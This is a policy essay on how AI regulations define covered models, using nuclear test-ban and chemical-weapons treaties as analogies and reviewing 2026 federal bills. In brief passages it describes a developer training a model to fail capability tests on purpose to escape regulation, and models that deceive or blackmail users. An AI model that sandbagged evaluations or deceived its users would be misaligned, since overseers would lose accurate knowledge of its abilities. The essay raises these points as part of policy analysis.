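| | Above ground, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Above ground, 1964–96 | Underground, 1964–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
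| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the three signatories tested only underground. The United States had already begun to move, with 57 underground tests in 1962, but it also tested 39 weapons above ground that year. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The timing and the comparison with countries outside the treaty both suggest that the treaty caused the change. This is stronger evidence than is available for most category boundaries.

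Fallout decreased sharply. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell to about 0.005 by 2000. Not all of this drop was due to the treaty, because 1961 and 1962 were unusually heavy years for testing and the dose would have fallen somewhat anyway. But without the treaty, the superpowers could have had more years like 1962, when they set off 117 weapons above ground.

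Underground tests did not trap all of the radiation. The United Nations describes the fallout from a fully contained test as negligible, but says one that vents to the surface can release considerable debris. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reports that many underground tests vented and contaminated the soil. It also notes that most test sites were on the lands of indigenous peoples, who still lived with the risk after the rest of the world had largely escaped it.

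The signatories therefore moved almost all their testing to the excluded category, underground tests. Fallout still decreased, because these tests released much less of it than atmospheric ones.

The treaty did little to slow the development of weapons. The three signatories set off 593 nuclear explosions through the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards. The Arms Control Association says that the great majority of all tests served to develop weapons or study their effects. Although American designers could by then test only underground, American factories produced the first warheads for land-based MIRVs in March 1970 and for submarine MIRVs two months later. The treaty did reduce the strontium in children's teeth, as some people had wanted, but it did not end the arms race as others had hoped.

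### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests after March 1976 to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, so that neither country could relabel a large weapons test as engineering.

Each government had to judge the size of the other's tests from far away, by the seismic waves they produced. Seismologists convert the magnitude *m* of the waves into a yield *Y*, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

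m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The value of b is about 0.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the magnitude becomes a large error in the yield. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8, so a 150-kiloton test could look like one of 85 or 265 kilotons.

The seismic magnitude of an explosion of a given yield depends on the rock. American scientists knew the true yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on older, colder rock that transmits waves better. In one widely used pair of formulas, an explosion at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the Kazakh signal would give a yield of more than 450 kilotons, over three times the limit.

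American officials corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists thought the government's correction was too small. The CIA later changed its method, which lowered its estimates, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

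The negotiators had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since designers cannot predict a new weapon's yield exactly. This allowance did not help settle a dispute over measurement, because each side could suspect that the other was well over the limit, and neither could prove its own compliance. Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed training compute have a similar measurement problem.

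The two countries settled the matter with more measurement. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, using seismometers and instruments close to the bomb. In 1990 they added rules for on-site measurement to the treaty, which came into force that December, more than sixteen years after they had signed it.

The 150-kiloton test threshold did not stop either country from building more powerful warheads. The W88, an American submarine warhead that went into production in 1988, has a yield of 475 kilotons, according to Norris and Cochran's updated tables (1997). Designers could test such a weapon at reduced yield and calculate how it would perform at full yield.

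The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size anywhere, removing both the boundary between tests in the air and tests underground and the size threshold. It has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. Even so, the Arms Control Association's tally, last reviewed in October 2025, lists only ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea.

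## Definitions meant to stop the shift

American and Soviet negotiators took about two decades to move their limits from launchers to warheads. The diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, tried to choose a definition that would not need such revision. AI rule-writers can use the same approach, or define the covered category by company, by capability, by a model's origins, by several tests at once or by use. None of these designs closes all four routes by which risk shifts (relabelling, redesign, substitution and neglect).

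### Define by purpose

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that, through its action on life processes, can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Arms-control lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

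A water company can hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect its supply, but the same gas in a barrel dropped from a helicopter is a chemical weapon. A laboratory that tests antidotes can keep a few grams of nerve agent, but it would find it very hard to justify a tonne. Inspectors can therefore check the quantity as well as the holder's stated purpose.

American device law also depends on intent, but a company can keep a chatbot out of the covered category by saying nothing. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is covered unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, so a government gains nothing by staying quiet about a stockpile. Inventing a new molecule does not help either, because the definition covers every toxic chemical.

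The Novichok nerve agents tested this definition. Soviet chemists developed them from the 1970s, reportedly in part to get round the lists of chemicals that negotiators were drawing up. The Convention's lists, called schedules, determine only which chemicals governments must declare and open to routine inspection. No Novichok agent was on them in March 2018, when someone used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia. Russia denied involvement but did not claim that the agent's absence from the schedules made it lawful.

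The member states added the main Novichok families to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the lists. The lists were out of date again within three months, but the ban still applied because the treaty's definition also covers redesigned agents. However, inspectors spend most of their time on listed chemicals, so nobody routinely looks for an unlisted agent like this one.

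The law-enforcement exception is a bigger weakness. It lets police use tear gas on a crowd at home, although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The treaty was unclear about whether the exception allowed this. The member states did not decide until December 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. A definition by purpose shifts the dispute from which products are covered to which purposes are allowed, and the limits of those purposes can be unclear too.

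This wide definition places little burden on lawful users of chemicals, since most of them need do nothing to comply. An AI version might cover any model able to help someone make a pathogen, unless its holder had a permitted purpose. It would cover the biology models that current AI laws leave out, and nobody could escape it by using less compute. But a developer could name a permitted purpose for almost any model, and there would be no quantity to check that claim against, because one copy of a model's weights serves a vaccine laboratory and an attacker equally well. The approach probably suits things that people order or accumulate, such as synthetic DNA, better than models.

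### Define by company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the few large companies at the frontier instead of regulating models. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

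They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a much weaker model that knows how to make them. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the combination might be. A company might also fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A rule about the company could cover all of these risks, which a rule about models would miss.

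Basing a company's duties on its total spending also prevents most attempts to avoid them by redesigning models. A covered company has the same duties if it stops a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP or sells a small model in place of a large one. Large companies are hard to relabel, and regulators can read accounts more easily than training logs.

A company could still try to split itself up to avoid the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Judges can look through a shell company to its owner, labour law can treat several businesses as a single employer, and banking law counts firms under common control together. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

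Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft statute, adds together the spending of all affiliates. It treats companies as affiliates if one owns 25 per cent or more of the other's voting interests, can appoint most of its board or "otherwise" has a controlling influence. Without that last test, a parent could avoid the definition by holding 24 per cent. Spending on contracted services also counts, so a company cannot lower its total by paying someone else to do its research. A licence fee for a finished model probably would not count, so a company could lower its total by buying models instead of developing them.

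The draft also changes the threshold to $1 billion over any 36 months. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the earlier figure, so it reaches smaller companies. But the draft drops the words about planned spending. A newly covered company would have to publish its safety framework within 120 days of its audited accounts first showing that it has crossed the threshold. A fast-growing developer could train and release a very capable model before the auditors finish.

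Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that small firms with dangerous models are a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, a rule for the largest developers would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the other developers. They suggest spending heavily on protecting infrastructure, and they think strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. A rule based on company size also does nothing to prevent substitution, in which users move from large companies' products to small companies' ones.

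Their definition of covered research includes only work aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, not narrow systems. A company could spend $2 billion on protein models without being covered. The definition of spending therefore still depends on the line between general and specialised models.

Over-inclusion is a smaller problem. A large company takes on duties for its harmless models as well as its dangerous ones, but Ball's draft lets it exclude models that cannot pose a serious catastrophic risk, provided it publishes its reasons. The company then draws another category boundary itself, in its own safety document.

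Others prefer to keep compute thresholds. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that the special problems of foundation models come from the models and not from their developers, who vary considerably. They think compute thresholds, combined with other tests, are better for now than thresholds based on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise in which a developer that trains one model above 10^26 FLOP becomes subject to rules covering all its risky activities. This would cover that developer's small models without requiring anyone to measure them, but it would not cover companies that train only small models.

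### Define by capability

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises by itself as models improve. Crossing the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

In May 2024, the California senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024", which fixed the performance standard at that year's level. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the purpose was to catch capable models that developers would learn to train with less compute. Legislators later removed the performance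 test.

Either version blocks the main kinds of redesign, because frontier performance still counts when a developer gets it from a small training run by using distillation or heavy computation at inference. But the two versions treat older models differently. Suppose a model in 2026 is just good enough to help a novice make a pathogen and is also among the best of its time. A frozen standard still covers it in 2030, along with hundreds of ordinary models that have overtaken it. A moving standard stops covering it once better models appear, although it would still be as useful to the novice as before.

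Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 proposal from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, tries to combine the two. It asks Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question and keep it up to date. It also wants the category to remain a relatively small number of models. These aims conflict if dangerous capabilities spread. If 40 companies can make a model that finds serious software flaws, a definition based on that capability would cover all 40, so keeping the category small would mean leaving most of them out.

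Someone also has to measure the capability, usually after training. Developers run most of the existing tests and have the best access to the model, and a low score would free them from duties. If the threshold were 80 per cent on a test of hacking skill, a developer whose model scored 82 could train it to answer a few questions wrongly, which takes much less work than making it safe.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a less dishonest version of the problem, in which a company has a reason not to look for a dangerous ability because finding one would bring it under the law. Most of what the public knows about these abilities comes from tests that the largest developers chose to run, so a law that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less.

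Rule-makers can reverse this incentive by covering a model until someone shows that it is weak. The EU does this above 10^25 FLOP, where the provider has to produce evidence to escape the presumption, so a provider that tests nothing stays covered. Below that threshold, ignorance again benefits the provider. *Legal Considerations* describes a stronger version, which it calls an epistemic element. It takes the idea from the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which American manufacturers need clearance to make any chemical that is not on an official list of known chemicals. A model would count as frontier until regulators understood it, so its developer would want them to learn as much as possible.

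A definition based on unfamiliarity would cover too many models, since nearly every new model is unfamiliar in some way. *Legal Considerations* predicts that regulators would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity, such as compute, or the power to classify models one at a time. Classifying models individually takes staff, which the EU's small evaluation unit would struggle to spare.

### Follow the model's origins

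New York tried to include distilled models in its definition of a covered model. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model below the compute threshold if a developer had distilled it from a covered model and spent more than $5 million on the compute to do so.

The March 2026 amendments that brought the law into line with California's removed the clause, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California's wording does not count the compute used to train a separate teacher model, so a distilled model is now outside the laws of California, New York and Illinois unless its own training passes 10^26 operations.

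The final text of SB 1047 would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds would have exempted nearly everyone who adapts a model, since fine-tuning seldom needs anywhere near that much compute.

These clauses block one kind of redesign well because they depend on how a developer made the model, not on its size. But it can be hard to prove that they apply. An official who examines a small model cannot easily tell which larger model's output was used to train it, particularly if the larger model was never released. Text written by chatbots is all over the internet, so almost every new language model learns a little from larger ones, and lawmakers have to specify how much of this learning brings a model under the clauses.

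Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a further case, in which a covered model does most of the work of discovering a more efficient architecture and the developer uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. The new model's ability comes from the covered one, though no data passed between them. If the law covers the new model, it must also specify what happens when people did half the work, or when the new model discovers the next architecture. A definition that reaches only one generation past the covered model would miss the generation after that, while one with no limit may end up covering most of the industry.

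Arnold and Bernardo suggest treating descendants differently according to the duty. Where a rule requires paperwork, regulators can accept one document for a whole family of similar models. But a rule that aims to prevent a particular harm may have to cover derived and distilled models to work. This approach would cut much of the over-inclusion, which could be severe when users have published tens of thousands of modified versions of a single model family. It would also reduce the incentive to distill, because the duties that distilled models escaped would mostly be the less burdensome ones.

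### Combine tests and let an agency change them

Legislators often combine several tests in one rule. If the tests are joined by "or", a developer can avoid the rule only if its model fails all of them, but if they are joined by "and", failing one is enough. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia avoided it by reducing the data rate alone.

The legislature first wrote SB 1047 to avoid covering too few models, then revised it to avoid covering too many. The earlier version joined a 2024 performance standard with "or", which made the definition harder to escape as training became more efficient. The final version replaced that standard with a $100 million cost condition joined by "and". *Legal Considerations* points out that this changed nothing in the short term, because a training run of 10^26 operations cost more than that anyway. Over time, it would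 have exempted more models as computing got cheaper.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill in Congress, shows how a combination of criteria can look broad but cover almost nothing. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for outputs in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. The biology criterion would have included specialised models, but the largest of those used about a hundredth of the compute the bill required. The bill also required a model to be accessible to users in the United States, so it would not have covered models that developers kept private.

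Letting an agency change the thresholds makes these mistakes less permanent. It does not prevent relabelling or redesign, but it shortens the time they remain worthwhile. It also reduces neglect, because someone has to examine the excluded category before deciding where to set the threshold. American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s show what happens otherwise. The government defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and commercial machines kept passing the threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Then the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

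A US agency ordinarily needs several months to several years to change a rule. It has to publish a proposal, take and answer comments, publish the final rule and wait another 30 to 60 days. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. An agency may skip steps for "good cause", and the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the waiting period for part of its October 2023 chip controls. Congress can also shorten the process or set a deadline.

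Courts also limit how agencies can define terms. Until 2024 they had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court ended that rule, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined small as a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to it. Today the court would choose the reading it found more faithful to the statute, and the department might well lose.

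The same could happen to an agency that decided a model trained with 10^24 operations was now a "frontier model". Congress can avoid this by expressly telling the agency to define the term. But a narrow instruction, such as one to update a compute threshold, may not let the agency replace compute with another measure when compute stops being informative. A very broad instruction might conflict with other doctrines that limit how much lawmaking Congress can delegate, which the Supreme Court has been tightening.

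Companies also need to plan. Arnold and Bernardo list the common objections to updating: changes may come as a surprise, an agency may stretch the law far beyond its original subject, and state agencies may lack the expertise. They recommend reviews on a fixed schedule and a purpose clause that limits what any update may cover, for instance only the most advanced models in some domain or those that substantially increase a named risk. A purpose clause might also help in court by showing that the agency is carrying out the legislature's decision.

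Recent AI rules and bills differ in how much power they give whoever updates the definition. The 2024 bill had the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. A 2025 bill would have let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. California requires only an annual reassessment. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold by delegated act but so far has not done so.

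### Regulate the use

A rule can also leave the product undefined and apply to what people do with it. The EU's ban on "nudification" works partly this way, as does the Illinois law against discriminatory hiring with AI. Neither depends on training compute, company size or whether the weights are public. Someone who puts a model to the forbidden use does not avoid the rule by redesigning the model or switching to another. The American order on crash reports took a similar approach by covering both driver assistance and automated driving.

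Rules on use work best where the harm is easy to recognise when it happens. Ball and Ramakrishnan think they work badly for the risks specific to frontier models. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the user has little chance of detecting the deception and may be its victim. A use rule makes no sense as protection against a system that blackmails its users. It also does nothing about a model that causes harm before anyone outside the developer has used it.

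Legislators must also describe the use, which can lead to over-inclusion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and users of AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on access to things like jobs, loans and health care. It defined a decision so broadly that a shop advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill might also have covered using a chatbot to help draft the job description.

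New York City went to the other extreme and defined hiring tools so narrowly that an employer could avoid the rule by changing how much weight it gave a tool's output. A rule based on use therefore needs a line somewhere between an algorithm that picks the successful applicant and one that only shows the advertisement. Such a rule doesn't have to define the product, but defining the use can be just as difficult.

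### What the 2026 federal proposals cover

Congress has several drafts that combine these designs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also circulated a draft to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October.

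| Proposal | What it covers | When the main check comes | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, in tiers by size, with thresholds for compute, revenue and spending | Independent audits | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government tests before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary |
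| Anthropic's draft | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Review by evaluators who can certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to defining by company. As introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin on 23 July, its requirements varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It followed a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes that draft as covering developers that train models using more than roughly 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

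That version also let a new Commerce official change the thresholds by rule, but only to raise them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). So the official could release companies that no longer needed watching, but could not bring in a small model that had become dangerous. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on the July bill, has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

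The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing system that checks models at release, so its obvious gap would be models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act closes that gap by having government evaluators inside the companies also test models before internal deployment. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government testing also partly addresses the question of who measures capability, since a developer can less easily fail a test on purpose when someone else runs it. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

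None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would replace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. When a federal law replaces state laws, a state may be unable to cover what the federal definition misses. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it.

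David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, made the opposite complaint, that the 10^25 line was too low. He said the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line, and that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

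The risk to start-ups depends on whether the draft bill also has a company-size condition. The framework that Anthropic published in June would have applied only to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs has described the bill as a translation of that framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the bill keeps the size condition, Sacks's objection mostly fails, because a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue is exempt unless it spends more than $1 billion on AI research. If the bill drops it, he has a good point, because many start-ups can raise the money for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Such a run costs around $10 million, based on a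 price of about $100 million for 10^26, and the price is falling.

Sacks's objection also has a drawback that he does not account for. A developer that wants to build a strong model while staying below 10^26 has to give up much less than one that wants to stay below 10^25. Being lower makes the 10^25 threshold cover more companies, but it also makes redesign less attractive. The size condition removes most of the burden on start-ups, but it also exempts capable models from small companies, which is the gap Ball and Ramakrishnan could not close.

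### One case under all six designs

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that it never releases. It uses this model to train a student model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly as good as the original at finding software flaws. A small affiliate, 30 per cent owned by the company, then publishes the student's weights. The student is below the EU's threshold and far below the American ones, and the affiliate has hardly any revenue.

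A purpose-based definition modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover the student, since it could do serious harm. The affiliate would answer that it published the model for security research, which is a permitted purpose. That may be true, and there is no stockpile to use as evidence against it. The roundabout route through the affiliate might count as evidence of bad faith, but a prosecutor would have to prove bad faith.

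**Company.** Ball's draft would add the affiliate's spending to the parent's, because the parent's 30 per cent stake is above the 25 per cent threshold, and both companies would be covered whatever the size of the student. The parent could cut its stake to 20 per cent, but it would struggle to deny a controlling influence because it trained the affiliate's only product. If it listed the student among the models too weak to matter, it would be making a false statement, which is a breach that a regulator can punish. The design fails if the parent sells the student to an unrelated small firm that then publishes it.

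A definition based on capability would cover the student if it matched the best models on record, and the EU could designate it on similar grounds. An unreleased teacher would not be on record, so it would not raise the standard that the student has to meet. But someone has to test the student, and the affiliate has a strong incentive not to. Outsiders could test the weights once they were published, but by then anyone could have a copy.

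New York's original clause seems written for this case. The teacher took more than 10^26 operations to train and would have cost about $200 million in compute. At the same price for compute, the student would have cost about $8 million, which is more than the $5 million the clause required. A student half the size would have cost $4 million and would not have been covered. To apply the clause, the state would also have had to learn that the teacher existed and had taught this student. Under the amended law, the student is not covered if it cost less than about $100 million.

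A rule can combine several tests, or an agency can update its threshold. If the tests are joined with "or", the rule applies when any one of them is met, and the company test probably would be. If compute and revenue are joined with "and", the rule misses the affiliate, which meets neither test. An agency could lower the threshold once it noticed the student model, but this would take months, and it could not recall the weights. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the agency could not lower the threshold at all.

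Breaking into a hospital's computers with the student would be a crime, as it would be with any other tool. A rule on use would make the affiliate liable only if it also covered suppliers who fail to prevent foreseeable misuse, as the nudification ban does. If the attacker were abroad and anonymous, a rule covering only use could not be enforced against anyone.

The company design does best here, mainly because nobody has to trace the student back to its teacher. The SAFE AI Act might do even better if training a student counts as deploying the teacher internally. Evaluators would then have examined the teacher before the company made the student, when a model could still be stopped.
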